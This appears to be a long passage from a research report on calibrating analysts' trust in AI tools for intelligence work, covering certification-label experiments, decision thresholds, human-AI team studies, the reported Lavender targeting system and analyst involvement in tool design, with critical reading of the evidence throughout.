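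Parliament then passed the Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024, which created a lighter procedure for bulk datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy, such as archives of published news. An agency can authorise itself to keep such a dataset if a judicial commissioner has approved the category it belongs to. This makes it easier to obtain material for training models. Neither Act sets a minimum accuracy for the models.

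Judicial commissioners at the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) review warrants, and its inspectors check how agencies use their powers. In 2019 IPCO criticised MI5, the domestic security service, for handling personal data unlawfully, though by October it was impressed by how quickly MI5 had responded. Permission to collect data therefore does not guarantee that an agency will later handle it lawfully. Babuta and colleagues argue that overseers need enough technical expertise to judge AI. Without it, an inspector could confirm that an analyst had recorded a reason for using a model, but could not judge whether the model was suitable.

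### Experiments with certification labels

Researchers have tested whether a certificate makes people trust an AI system, almost always with members of the public. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people online to imagine investing an inheritance of €10,000. One group had a software adviser with no certificate, and another had one that a reliable agency had certified as unbiased. A third had one with formal verification, a mathematical proof that it would take their investment preferences into account. A fourth had a certified human adviser. Participants decided how much money to hand over, then learned whether the investment had succeeded.

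The type of assurance had almost no effect on trust, while success or failure changed it substantially. The median investment was higher among people with the verified adviser. However, the abstract gives the medians as €65,000 and €50,000, several times what participants had, so at least one figure in the abstract must be a misprint.

These participants were not obviously wrong to ignore the proof. Formal verification covers every possible input, which no test can do, but only for the property that somebody chose to prove. An adviser could give every cautious customer a low-risk portfolio and still choose poor investments. Likewise, a proof that small changes to an image never alter a classifier's label does not show that the label is right.

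Studies disagree about whether labels and seals increase trust. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, combined 12 interviews with a survey of 302 people and found that labels increased trust and willingness to use AI, especially when the stakes were high. Labels eased worries about privacy more readily than worries about performance. *Beyond Black Boxes* reports three studies in which a simple label raised trust and the intention to use a system. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally made no difference, except that people trusted the system more if they trusted the institution that issued the seal. Verification seals were the kind participants most wanted, even though they understood them less well than the others.

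*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) proposes a "tipping point" as one explanation, suggesting that labels may work best for moderately trustworthy systems and have less effect on those that people already trust or distrust strongly. This would reconcile some of the findings, but it could also be used to explain away almost any null result unless researchers specify the tipping point in advance.

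A label's effect may also fade with use. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a vendor's summary of an academic paper, describes an experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before they started, people rated their trust in certified systems at 3.53 on average and in uncertified ones at 3.19, and they were slightly less vigilant with the certified ones. Afterwards the system's reliability mattered most, and certified systems that performed badly disappointed people more than uncertified ones did. A vendor's summary is weak evidence, but the pattern matches what Tausch and colleagues found when they told people how their investments had done.

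The participants in these experiments could see how well the system had performed. An analyst often can't, so a certificate could influence her for much longer. She also knows who issued it, and the finding about trusted institutions suggests that the testers' approval would matter to her if she respects them. However, none of the participants was an analyst using a classified tool.

Testing could still be worthwhile even if labels never changed anyone's trust, because it can keep a bad tool from reaching analysts. But a certificate that is valid for one use could make people less watchful when they use the tool for another.

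### The reported approval of Lavender

The most serious public allegation about approval concerns Lavender, a system that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender used machine learning to rate how likely people were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

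According to these accounts, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of the people the system had marked and found it about 90 per cent accurate. After this check, about two weeks into the war, the army authorised officers to adopt the system's lists without examining the underlying intelligence for each person. The military denies much of this.

| Question | The officers' account | The military's account |
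|---|---|---|
| What is the system? | A model that identifies suspected militants | A database for cross-referencing intelligence sources |
| Who identifies targets? | Officers largely adopted the system's list | Analysts examine each target independently |
| What checks took place? | Often about 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target was a man | Checks that each target meets the definitions in international law and military rules |

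The two sides agree that the military has a system that combines information on suspected members of armed groups, but they disagree about nearly everything else that matters here. The Guardian's report, published the same day, is not independent confirmation because it used testimony from the same officers. The Guardian also reported on a video of a 2023 conference at which an officer from Israel's signals-intelligence unit described using machine learning to find militants in 2021. The video makes it harder to accept the military's broad statement that it does not use AI to identify militants, but it does not show what happened with Lavender after October 2023. The military has not published the sample, the criteria for a correct answer or any document approving the system, so the sample check and its result remain allegations.

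If the officers' account is accurate, the approval rested on a real test, and its main weakness was the error rate it accepted rather than sampling error. If the sample had 300 people and the system was right about 270, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 86 to 93 per cent. But at 90 per cent accuracy, a list of 37,000 would include 3,700 people whom the system had wrongly marked. Checking that a target was male would catch very few of these errors.

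The figure would also apply only to the list that staff had sampled. The officers said that the number of people marked changed with the threshold for counting someone as a militant. Lowering a threshold usually brings in weaker cases, so accuracy falls and the earlier sample no longer describes the list. The figure depends, too, on what the checkers counted as correct. A person's connection to Hamas does not by itself make him a lawful target, since the organisation also employed civil servants and police officers. International humanitarian law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and a sample average can't verify any one person's status.

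If the military's denial is true, officers did not adopt the list automatically. The system would still need testing, because an error in a database can mislead an analyst even if she examines every target herself. How accurate the system has to be depends on how she uses its output. A list that is right nine times in ten could be a reasonable place to start an investigation, where following up a wrong name might waste an afternoon.

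## How the type of task changes the trust that is warranted

How far an analyst should rely on a tool depends on the consequences of a mistake, whether she can check the output, how subjective the answer is and how much time she has.

### When to act on a score

The earlier rule for accepting a flag works for any task where the analyst can roughly estimate how bad each mistake would be. If C_false is the loss from acting on a false output and C_miss the loss from ignoring a true one, she should act when the probability *p* that the output is right is higher than C_false / (C_false + C_miss). Only the ratio of the losses matters. An agency's analysts may agree that missing a message is about 50 times worse than reading one for nothing, even though no agency can say what a missed message costs in pounds.

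If missing a relevant message is 50 times as bad as reading an irrelevant one, an analyst should read any message with more than a 1/51, or about 2 per cent, chance of being relevant. Suppose 1,000 messages each have a 2 per cent chance. Reading them all means about 980 needless readings. Ignoring them all means missing about 20 relevant messages, which is as bad as 1,000 needless readings, so reading them is slightly better.

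Suppose the decision is whether to detain the sender. If a wrong detention does 50 units of harm and a missed one does 10, the threshold rises to 50/60, or about 83 per cent.

The triage tool in the earlier example flagged 1,089 live messages, of which 90 (about 8 per cent) were relevant.

| Use of the 1,089 flags | Threshold | Cost of acting on all | Cost of ignoring all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to read | 2% | 999 × 1 = 999 | 90 × 50 = 4,500 |
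| Choosing whom to detain | 83% | 999 × 50 = 49,950 | 90 × 10 = 900 |

Although the model and its flags are identical in both rows, an analyst can rightly use the flags to choose what to read, while a police officer would be badly wrong to use them to make arrests.

The rule works only if the stated probabilities are accurate. If outputs marked 90 per cent are right only 70 per cent of the time, an officer who acts on anything above 83 per cent will act on many outputs that he should have ignored. How much weight to give each kind of error is also a judgement about what matters, so someone with the authority to make that judgement should set the weights.

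### When the analyst can check

Often she can check an output before deciding. If a check costs *k* and gives a certain answer, checking has the lowest expected cost when *p* lies between *k*/C_miss and 1 − *k*/C_false. With the detention costs and a check that costs 1, she should check everything between 10 and 98 per cent. That includes an output at 90 per cent, even though it is above the threshold of 83 per cent. If a check costs more than about 8.3, it is never worth making, and the simple threshold applies.

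Time pressure matters mainly because it makes the delay caused by checking more harmful. An hour's delay matters little for a written assessment but a great deal when a target is moving. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite reporting that American commanders in the war against Iran used the Maven Smart System to get information for decisions in minutes instead of hours or days. It is less clear whether haste itself makes people over-rely on a tool. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on computational pathology, notes conflicting results and suggests that the effect depends on the task.

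People are more likely to defer to software when its outputs are harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking an answer was easier than working it out alone, which is consistent with the factory workers' results.

### Five analytic tasks

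The table gives the usual position for each task, though particular cases will differ.

| Task | Usually the worse mistake | Can the analyst check? | Subjectivity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Missing a relevant item | Flagged items easily, discarded items hardly at all | Moderate, since relevance depends on the question | Seconds per item |
| Object identification | Depends on the use | Often, if the image is clear | Low | Seconds to hours |
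| Summarising | Leaving out something important | False statements easily, omissions only by reading the original | Moderate | Minutes to hours |
| Causal judgement | A confident wrong explanation | Seldom, and perhaps only years later | High | Days to weeks |
| Recommending action | A harmful action | Often only after acting | High, since it depends on values | Seconds to months |

How much trust an object-identification tool warrants depends partly on how its labels are used. The task looks like the easiest to trust a tool with, because there is usually a correct answer and an image to check it against. But the label "missile launcher" might go into a monthly count of equipment, where one wrong label may cancel out another, or onto a list of targets, where errors can't cancel out.

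Causal judgement is difficult for a different reason, which is that analysts cannot check it directly. If troops move to a border a week before a coup, a model can report both events correctly and still be wrong that one led to the other. The analyst can verify the dates but not what would have happened had the troops stayed in barracks, so there is no record of right and wrong answers from which to estimate *p*. British officials are more confident in AI for detecting events than for explaining them, which fits this difference. A language model can easily produce a fluent account of why a coup happened whether or not it is true, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) adds that models' fluent explanations make their advice seem more credible.

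A tool that recommends action has to apply its own probability threshold. An analyst who sees only the word "detain" can't tell whether the model was 95 per cent sure, or only 40 per cent sure but gave little weight to the harm of wrongful detention. She might accept the model's estimate but disagree with that weighting. The tool is safer if it reports the probability and leaves the threshold to the person accountable for the decision.

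### People, AI and both together

The meta-analysis that found human-AI teams doing worse than the better of the two alone also compared kinds of task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, all published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of scores. A positive figure means the combination did better.

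| People with AI, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

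People chose between fixed options in decision tasks, as an analyst does when she labels a vehicle, and produced open-ended content in creation tasks, as she does when she drafts a summary. Only 34 of the results came from creation tasks, so the gain on them could be due to chance, but the difference between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference on average.

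One experiment in the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues tested different tasks using the same screen, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, while people identifying birds scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. The AI alone scored 73 per cent on both tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. If so, an analyst adds most on tasks she is already good at, and her review may make the results worse when the model outperforms her.

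That conclusion depends on how researchers score the results, because many of these experiments used a single measure of overall accuracy. In the chest X-ray study by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists who saw only the model's score had slightly lower balanced accuracy than the model alone. Yet they found 90.4 per cent of the X-rays with lesions, while the model alone found 71.4 per cent. Combined with the balanced accuracy scores, these figures imply that the radiologists raised false alarms on about 32 per cent of the clear X-rays, against 7 per cent for the model. Involving radiologists was still an improvement if missing a lesion is much worse than ordering a needless follow-up.

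*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the data. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. The combination did better where people and AI divided the work between them. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. But people may have gained simply by agreeing more often with a stronger AI, as in the early studies that Bansal and colleagues criticised, and the researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory. They also checked only 30 papers by hand at each step.

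Medical trials offer closer evidence on causal judgement, since a diagnosis explains a patient's symptoms. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone did well. In a 2025 trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer. In a 2026 trial, doctors made better diagnoses with AI, whether they used it for a first or a second opinion. Neither of the later trials showed that doctors with AI did better than AI alone. The cases in these trials had answers that examiners could mark, but assessments of a foreign government's motives usually do not.

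That difference may explain some of the disappointing results for explanations. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the first meta-analysis and found that only ten had told participants the right answer after each case. When participants got both explanations and this feedback, people and AI together tended to beat the better of the two alone (g = 0.30), but with explanations and no feedback they did worse (g = −0.31). The positive figure rests on 24 results and could be due to chance, and no study had varied only the feedback. Still, an imagery analyst can sometimes learn within days what a vehicle was, while an analyst who explains coups may never find out whether the explanation was right.

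### Identifying aircraft

Few experiments use military tasks. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which was randomly right or wrong. They could change their answer after seeing it.

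People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. Among those who received AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge encourages automation bias, a tendency to over-rely on automated advice. People switched about 3 or 4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Like the switch fraction described earlier, these rates don't measure whether people were right to change their answers.

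Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin later ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the first study. In the easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of all these rounds, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. In only those easier rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for practice scores and other differences.

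The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when it was still in testing (8.5 against 4.6 per cent). The public made almost no distinction. This is some evidence that military users pay attention to assurance, although the cadets read only one sentence about it. The researchers attribute this to West Point's training, but they did not vary the training, and the two surveys were three years apart.

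Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups showed "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to use good automated advice, in about 45 per cent of rounds. This figure is probably far too high. The advice was right in only about half of the rounds, so a rate of 45 per cent would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. They count anyone who did not switch as having rejected the advice, which seems to include cadets who had already given the right answer.

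### Experts who ignored advice and experts who followed it

National security professionals have been more clearly reluctant to take advice. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) compared 70 of them, mostly American government employees and contractors, with 301 members of the public. Everyone estimated a person's weight from a photograph and the probabilities of three events, including Britain formally beginning to leave the European Union before July 2017. They could revise their answers after seeing advice that the researchers attributed either to an algorithm or to people.

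The public gave more weight to advice on forecasts when they thought an algorithm had produced it. The professionals gave the advice little weight whether or not they thought it came from an algorithm, so they were resisting advice in general rather than algorithms. Their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm. However, there were only three forecasts, and the advice on one of them was poor. It gave a 12 per cent chance of sanctions in response to a cyber attack, and the sanctions came two days before the deadline.

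Radiologists reading mammograms made the opposite mistake and relied too heavily on AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists saw suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent.

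These experiments differ in too many ways to show that the task caused the difference. It may also have arisen because the forecasters had their own first answers to defend, while the radiologists had just watched the AI get ten cases right. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) is more reassuring about experts. It found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not, and all four used experts on tasks from their own work. An agency would need to test its own analysts on the task they will do before assuming either result applies to them.

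### The messages a filter discards

In triage, an analyst reads each flagged message before anyone acts on it, which is a good reason to accept a tool whose flags are usually wrong. The messages the tool leaves out carry more risk, because nobody reads them and no later step corrects the mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in aviation and monitoring tasks, people overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag. The aircraft experiments could not measure this effect, because participants always received advice before they could change an answer. Analysts may also feel little pressure to look for missed messages, since Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action.

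In the earlier example, the tool discarded 98,911 messages, ten of them relevant. If missing a relevant message is 50 times as bad as reading an irrelevant one, the analyst is right to leave the discarded messages unread. Reading them all would prevent ten misses, which are as bad as 500 needless readings, but would require about 98,900 needless readings. If one of the ten might warn of a bombing, a miss could be much worse. Reading everything becomes worthwhile when a miss is nearly 10,000 times as bad as a needless reading. But this calculation depends on how many of the discarded messages are relevant, which the analyst doesn't know.

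She can estimate it by reading a random sample of 1,000 discarded messages each month, which takes a little over eight hours at 30 seconds a message. If the tool misses all 100 relevant messages every month, one month's sample has about a 64 per cent chance of including at least one of them. After three months the chance is about 95 per cent, so the agency would probably discover a total failure within that time.

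Measuring a good tool precisely takes far more work. To be 95 per cent confident that the tool had missed no more than 20 relevant messages in a month, an analyst would have to read about 14,000 of the messages it discarded and find nothing relevant. This would take about three weeks. If the month's discarded messages included ten relevant ones, she would probably find at least one and have to read more.

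An analyst checking a sample of the messages a tool rejected can save time by reading more of those that scored just below the cut-off, since they are more likely to be relevant. This won't find relevant messages that scored very low, such as those in which smugglers use new code words, so part of the sample must still be random.

Sampling also reduces the privacy that automated filtering gives people whose messages are irrelevant. An agency that samples 1,000 messages a month needs legal authority to open them and a rule for deleting what it reads.

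## What happens when analysts take part in building the tool

Analysts usually know better than developers how long a check takes, which messages matter and how much harm a missed one could do, which is a good reason to involve them in building the tool. Another common reason is the hope that analysts will trust a tool they helped to make, but extra trust is useful only if the tool is better or the analysts have learned when to doubt it.

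The 2022 CETaS report recommended that analysts help prototype and test both the models and their graphical interfaces. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, the report argued that developers need to understand analysts' real working environments because how analysts handle a model's output depends so much on context. Knack, the lead author, also said it was difficult to present the right amount of technical information about a model's performance for users to keep an appropriate level of trust.

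Developers can hardly predict by themselves how analysts will interpret a tool's performance figures. They may understand why a useful triage tool has a precision of only 8 per cent, but an analyst who sees that figure may conclude that the tool is broken. Watching a few analysts use an early version would reveal the misunderstanding before release.

### Four ways of taking part

"Involving analysts" can mean anything from a half-hour interview to the power to stop a release.

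| Form of involvement | What the analyst does | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | Describes her work | What the developers decide to build |
| Prototype test | Tries an early version on sample material | The tool's fit to the work, and her understanding of its faults |
| Labelling and correction | Supplies right answers or marks mistakes | The model's accuracy, and her impression of it |
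| Say over design and release | Chooses features, sets acceptable error rates, can refuse a release | The tool's fit, and whether it reaches users at all |

Suppose an analyst on the maritime team tests the triage tool. She notices that it flags every automatic position report from a shipping company, and the developers correct this, so the tool works better for everyone who uses it. She also learns that it handles Dutch slang badly, so she reads those messages herself. That knowledge helps only her unless somebody writes it down. Finally, her pride in having helped build the tool leads her to accept flags she would once have questioned, which makes her decisions worse.

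People can feel such ownership even when their influence is slight. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, cite research in which users who could adjust the settings of a system that recommended things to read rated the same recommendations as more relevant. These users also tended to accept recommendations immediately after making an adjustment. Other research they cite found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. Letting people modify a tool may help where they wrongly avoid a good one, but it would increase their willingness to use a bad one just as much.

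Few users will take part in building a tool. If five of a service's 200 analysts do, the other 195 benefit only from improvements to the tool and from anything the five tell them about the experience. The 195 may still trust the tool more because colleagues were involved, as happened in some of the cases Dorton examined. By the standard set out earlier for approval and reputation, that trust is justified only if the five could have changed the tool or stopped its release.

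### Interviews with defence analysts

Cognitive task analysis is a set of methods for learning what experts notice, know and decide as they work. In *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* (2021), Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong used one of these methods with analysts in British Defence Intelligence. They interviewed seven people by video for about 30 to 45 minutes each, then left out one whose job was very different from the others'. Each analyst described a memorable task from start to finish, including what they did and what they considered.

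One researcher grouped the analysts' statements into themes and drew a diagram of each analyst's reasoning, which that analyst checked. The themes followed the stages of analysis, from the event that prompts it to the final claim, although analysts often went back and forth between them. The researchers then suggested how software for each stage could support the analysts' expertise.

| Stage | Example of a tool | What the tool should offer |
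|---|---|---|
| Noticing that something needs analysis | Alerts about unusual patterns | An account of what is normal and why this is not |
| Understanding the request | Search for similar past reports | The features that make a past report similar |
| Forming a first picture | Predictions of social unrest | Reasons, sources and missing information |
| Following lines of inquiry | Suggested lines to pursue | A way to inspect and add lines, including those with no data yet |
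| Testing a hypothesis | Counter-arguments | A way to argue back and rate sources |
| Making a claim | Automatic report drafting | Control over which findings stand out |

In interviews, analysts described work that a developer could easily overlook. One said that customers often don't know exactly what they need, so analysts ask what the customer wants to do with the answer and what they have already read. A tool could therefore answer the original question perfectly and still not give the customer what they need. Another analyst stressed the need for a record that would still explain a judgement "a month later, or 3 years later". Even an accurate summariser would not meet that need if it kept no link to its source documents.

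Hepenstal and colleagues also found that analysts acquire their expertise through the work that software might take over. An analyst learns what is unusual by reading many ordinary reports, so a tool that reads them for her could weaken her expertise, as practitioners at the SCSP workshops feared. The researchers therefore want alerts to include a description of what is normal. The proposal is sensible, but they did not test it, and a description may teach her less than reading the reports did.

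Six people are enough to discover common problems but too few to show how common they are. If a problem affects 30 per cent of analysts, the chance that at least one of six randomly chosen analysts has it is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88 per cent. For a problem that affects 5 per cent, the chance is only about 26 per cent. Even an analyst who has the problem may not mention it if she has worked around it for so long that she no longer notices it.

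The study provides guidance for designers but no evidence about trust. The analysts did not use a tool, and the researchers left the design of one to later work. The researchers also had no tool designed without interviews to compare against, so it is unknown how many of the suggestions an experienced designer would have made anyway.

### Interviews for a tailored daily report

The Summer Conference on Applied Data Science is a programme at North Carolina State University whose participants work towards software that would write each intelligence analyst a tailored daily report. In 2022 it lasted eight weeks. In *Preliminary Perspectives on Information Passing in the Intelligence Community*, Block, Bookner and colleagues (2023) describe a second set of interviews, which they held there with analysts who had between six months and 26 years of experience. The interviewers asked the analysts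 how they received information and where they sent it, and avoided asking which features they wanted in the tool.

The analysts repeatedly said they had too much to read, which supports the case for a summarising tool. But they described another problem that better summaries alone would not solve. Some finished reports "die" in a database because the system sends no notification or the right people miss it. More than once, it took a phone call to make sure somebody had seen an important report.

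Those calls also let the caller explain the difficult sections. A tailored report could alert analysts to work they would have missed, but it could also lead colleagues to stop calling, and their explanations would be lost. Block and colleagues therefore want the tool to support informal conversations. A developer working only from a database of reports could not know that these conversations took place.

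In the interviews, many analysts insisted that they worked alone and had their own methods, yet they often described colleagues passing on news across a cubicle wall. A team that took the analysts' claim to work alone literally might build a tool for solitary readers. It therefore helps to watch people work as well as interview them, and the US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) recommends both for understanding the setting in which people will use a system.

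Block and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They had finished only a first round of analysis, and some points came up in only one interview. They worked from written notes rather than recordings. They recruited through flyers and direct approaches at a data science conference, so their volunteers were probably more interested in new software than most analysts. Analysts who dislike such tools may have the most useful objections to them, but are unlikely to volunteer for a study recruited this way.

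### Experts judging a working tool

An analyst using a working version of the software can see how it affects her reasoning, whereas in an interview she has to imagine the software. *Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis* (Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues, 2023) reports an expert evaluation of tools meant to support analysts without becoming opaque or encouraging inappropriate trust. The US Army Research Laboratory and Britain's Ministry of Defence sponsored the research, which draws on argument mapping and records of where information came from.

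An argument map sets out claims, the evidence for them and the objections to them. Software can then work out which claims to accept. In a common version of the method, a claim is accepted if every objection to it is defeated by another accepted argument.

Suppose an informant reports that weapons are passing through a port. An analyst enters the objection that he has lied before, and the tool rejects the claim. She then finds a customs record that seems to confirm his story. This defeats the objection, so the tool accepts the claim again. Later she learns that the customs officer got his information from the same informant. She enters this as an objection to the record, and the tool rejects both the record and the original claim. A note of where each item came from would help her notice the connection.

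Experts who try such a tool can judge whether the map resembles their own reasoning and whether they can see why a claim has lost support, but they are less able to judge whether the tool leads to better conclusions. The software works only with the arguments an analyst enters, so if she never thinks of the objection about the informant, it will show the claim as well supported. A neat map might even make her more confident in the claim. To test whether the tool improves conclusions, researchers would have to give analysts cases with known answers and compare their conclusions with and without the map.

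Experts may also prefer the less helpful design, as most people did in the experiment with photographs of meals. Analysts who test a prototype should therefore work through cases with planted mistakes, so that developers can check whether the version analysts prefer is also the more helpful one.

### Correcting the model's reasons

Analysts work most directly on the model when they label its outputs. In the simplest case, an analyst marks an output as right or wrong, and the developers add her answer to the training data. This can keep a model up to date as smugglers change their vocabulary. Active learning reduces the work by having her label only the items likely to improve the model most, often those where its predictions are least certain.

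She can also correct the model's reasons. If a classifier recognises missile launchers by the desert behind them, confirming a correct label would not fix that mistake. If she marks the sand as irrelevant, the software can make copies of the image with different backgrounds and the same label, and train the model on them. Honeycutt and colleagues cite research in which adding such examples improved both the model's performance and its explanations, compared with ordinary active learning.

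The analyst's correction may be mistaken, and if it is, the error will affect everyone who uses the tool. Developers also need to keep her training labels separate from the labels they use for testing. If the same three analysts provide both, a high score may mean only that the model reproduces their judgements. Other analysts should label the test material or, better, developers should test the model on cases where later events revealed the answer.

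### When giving feedback lowers trust

Correcting a model's mistakes can lower people's trust in it. In a 2020 study, Honeycutt and colleagues asked people to review a system that found human faces in photographs. Those who corrected its mistakes underestimated its accuracy and trusted it less than those who did not. This happened whether the system improved, stayed the same or got worse. The researchers suggested that spending time correcting mistakes made them easier to remember.

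Their 2026 paper extends this work with three experiments. In each one, the system's accuracy stayed at 80 per cent, and participants estimated it after each of three rounds.

In the first experiment, everyone said whether the system had handled each photograph correctly. Half of them also had to delete wrong boxes and draw new ones around faces it had missed. Some participants were told that the system would learn from their answers between rounds, although it never did. The other two experiments used passages from history and computer science textbooks. The system guessed the subject of each passage and highlighted the five words that had contributed most to its guess. Some participants gave no feedback, others corrected the subject and rated the highlighted words, and a third group also chose better words.

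| Task | Participants | Effect of more detailed feedback | Perceived accuracy over the three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces in photographs | 107 online workers | More negative view of how the system changed; no significant effect on trust | Fell |
| Textbook passages, fixed order | 144 online workers | None found | Rose |
| Textbook passages, varied order | 94 students | None found | Rose |

The first experiment supports the 2020 finding less strongly than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but in the results the difference in perceived accuracy just missed statistical significance and the difference in trust was not significant. Participants who corrected boxes did think the system had deteriorated more, but this effect was small. Two of the four groups came from the 2020 study, so the experiment is not an independent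 replication.

Honeycutt and colleagues think the difference between the tasks comes from how subjective the feedback was. Whether a photograph contains a face at a given spot is a matter of fact, so the user is correcting an obvious failure. People can reasonably disagree about which five words best identify a passage as history, so changing the list may feel more like teaching the system one's own way of thinking. If this is right, an analyst who regularly corrects vehicle labels may come to distrust the tool, while one who adjusts what counts as relevant may not.

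People may instead have become more positive because they learned how the system worked, since the text system showed reasons for its answers and the boxes around faces hardly did. The subject of each passage was also a matter of fact, and only the choice of words was subjective. The researchers acknowledge that they did not vary subjectivity by itself. They could do so by giving everyone the same messages, then asking one group to correct the system's answers on whether each message mentions a ship and another to choose the words that make it suspicious.

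Feedback can't have caused the rise in perceived accuracy in the text experiments, since people who gave none also thought the system was improving. The rise still matters to an agency because its analysts may report after a month that a tool has got better when only their familiarity with it has changed.

Participants in the face experiment who believed that the system was learning from them trusted it no more than those who didn't. In research on human teams, people trusted a leader more if he considered their views, and less if he asked for them and then ignored them. Analysts who spend days on a prototype may well react to its developers the same way. If the developers listed what they did with each suggestion, and why, analysts could at least see whether their suggestions had been considered.

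### Whether the lower trust was better calibrated

In the 2020 study, the people who gave feedback underestimated the system's accuracy, so on average their trust was less well calibrated. Lower trust would be welcome if people had trusted the system too much. The text experiments are harder to interpret because participants wrongly thought the system had improved, but if their first estimates were too low, their later, higher ones may have been closer to the true accuracy of 80 per cent.

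Underestimating a tool's accuracy does harm only if it changes what the analyst does. Suppose checking an output means a loss of 1, acting on a wrong one means a loss of 4, and ignoring the outputs would be worse than checking or accepting them all. If the tool is right 80 per cent of the time, accepting everything loses an average of 0.8 per output, so checking isn't worthwhile. An analyst who thinks the tool is right only 70 per cent of the time will expect to lose 1.2 per output by accepting everything, so she will check everything and lose 0.2 more per output than necessary.

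If a tool is right 80 per cent of the time and acting on a wrong output means a loss of 10 units, accepting everything loses an average of 2 units per output. Checking an output uses 1 unit. An analyst who has corrected the tool's errors may believe it is right only 70 per cent of the time, but this does no harm because she should check at either accuracy. A colleague who believes it is right 95 per cent of the time would expect to lose only 0.5 units per output by accepting everything, so he would skip the checks and lose 1 unit more per output than if he had checked. Where mistakes are serious, the distrust that comes from correcting errors may be safer than too much trust.

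These experiments measured what people thought of the system, not whether they relied on it when they should have. The results include only participants who recognised at least 75 per cent of the system's errors and at least 75 per cent of its correct outputs. People who can see for themselves that a box is in the wrong place hardly need a general opinion of the system. An analyst depends on hers much more when she can't tell whether a particular output is right.

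Active learning can mislead analysts about a model's accuracy, even if they remember its results perfectly. Suppose a model sorts 95 per cent of 10,000 messages correctly, but only 60 per cent of the 200 with the lowest confidence scores. An analyst who labels those 200 will see 80 mistakes. If nobody has told her how the messages were chosen, she will reasonably conclude that the model is poor. Her impression will also be out of date, because the next version will have learned from her corrections. Developers could prevent both errors by having her check a random sample of the new version's outputs before she starts using it.

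### A trial of involvement

None of these studies compared the decisions of analysts who had helped build a tool with those of analysts who had not. The interviews involved analysts but no tool, while the feedback experiments had control groups but used members of the public and students. Trust can be measured with a questionnaire, which is much easier than measuring the quality of an intelligence judgement.

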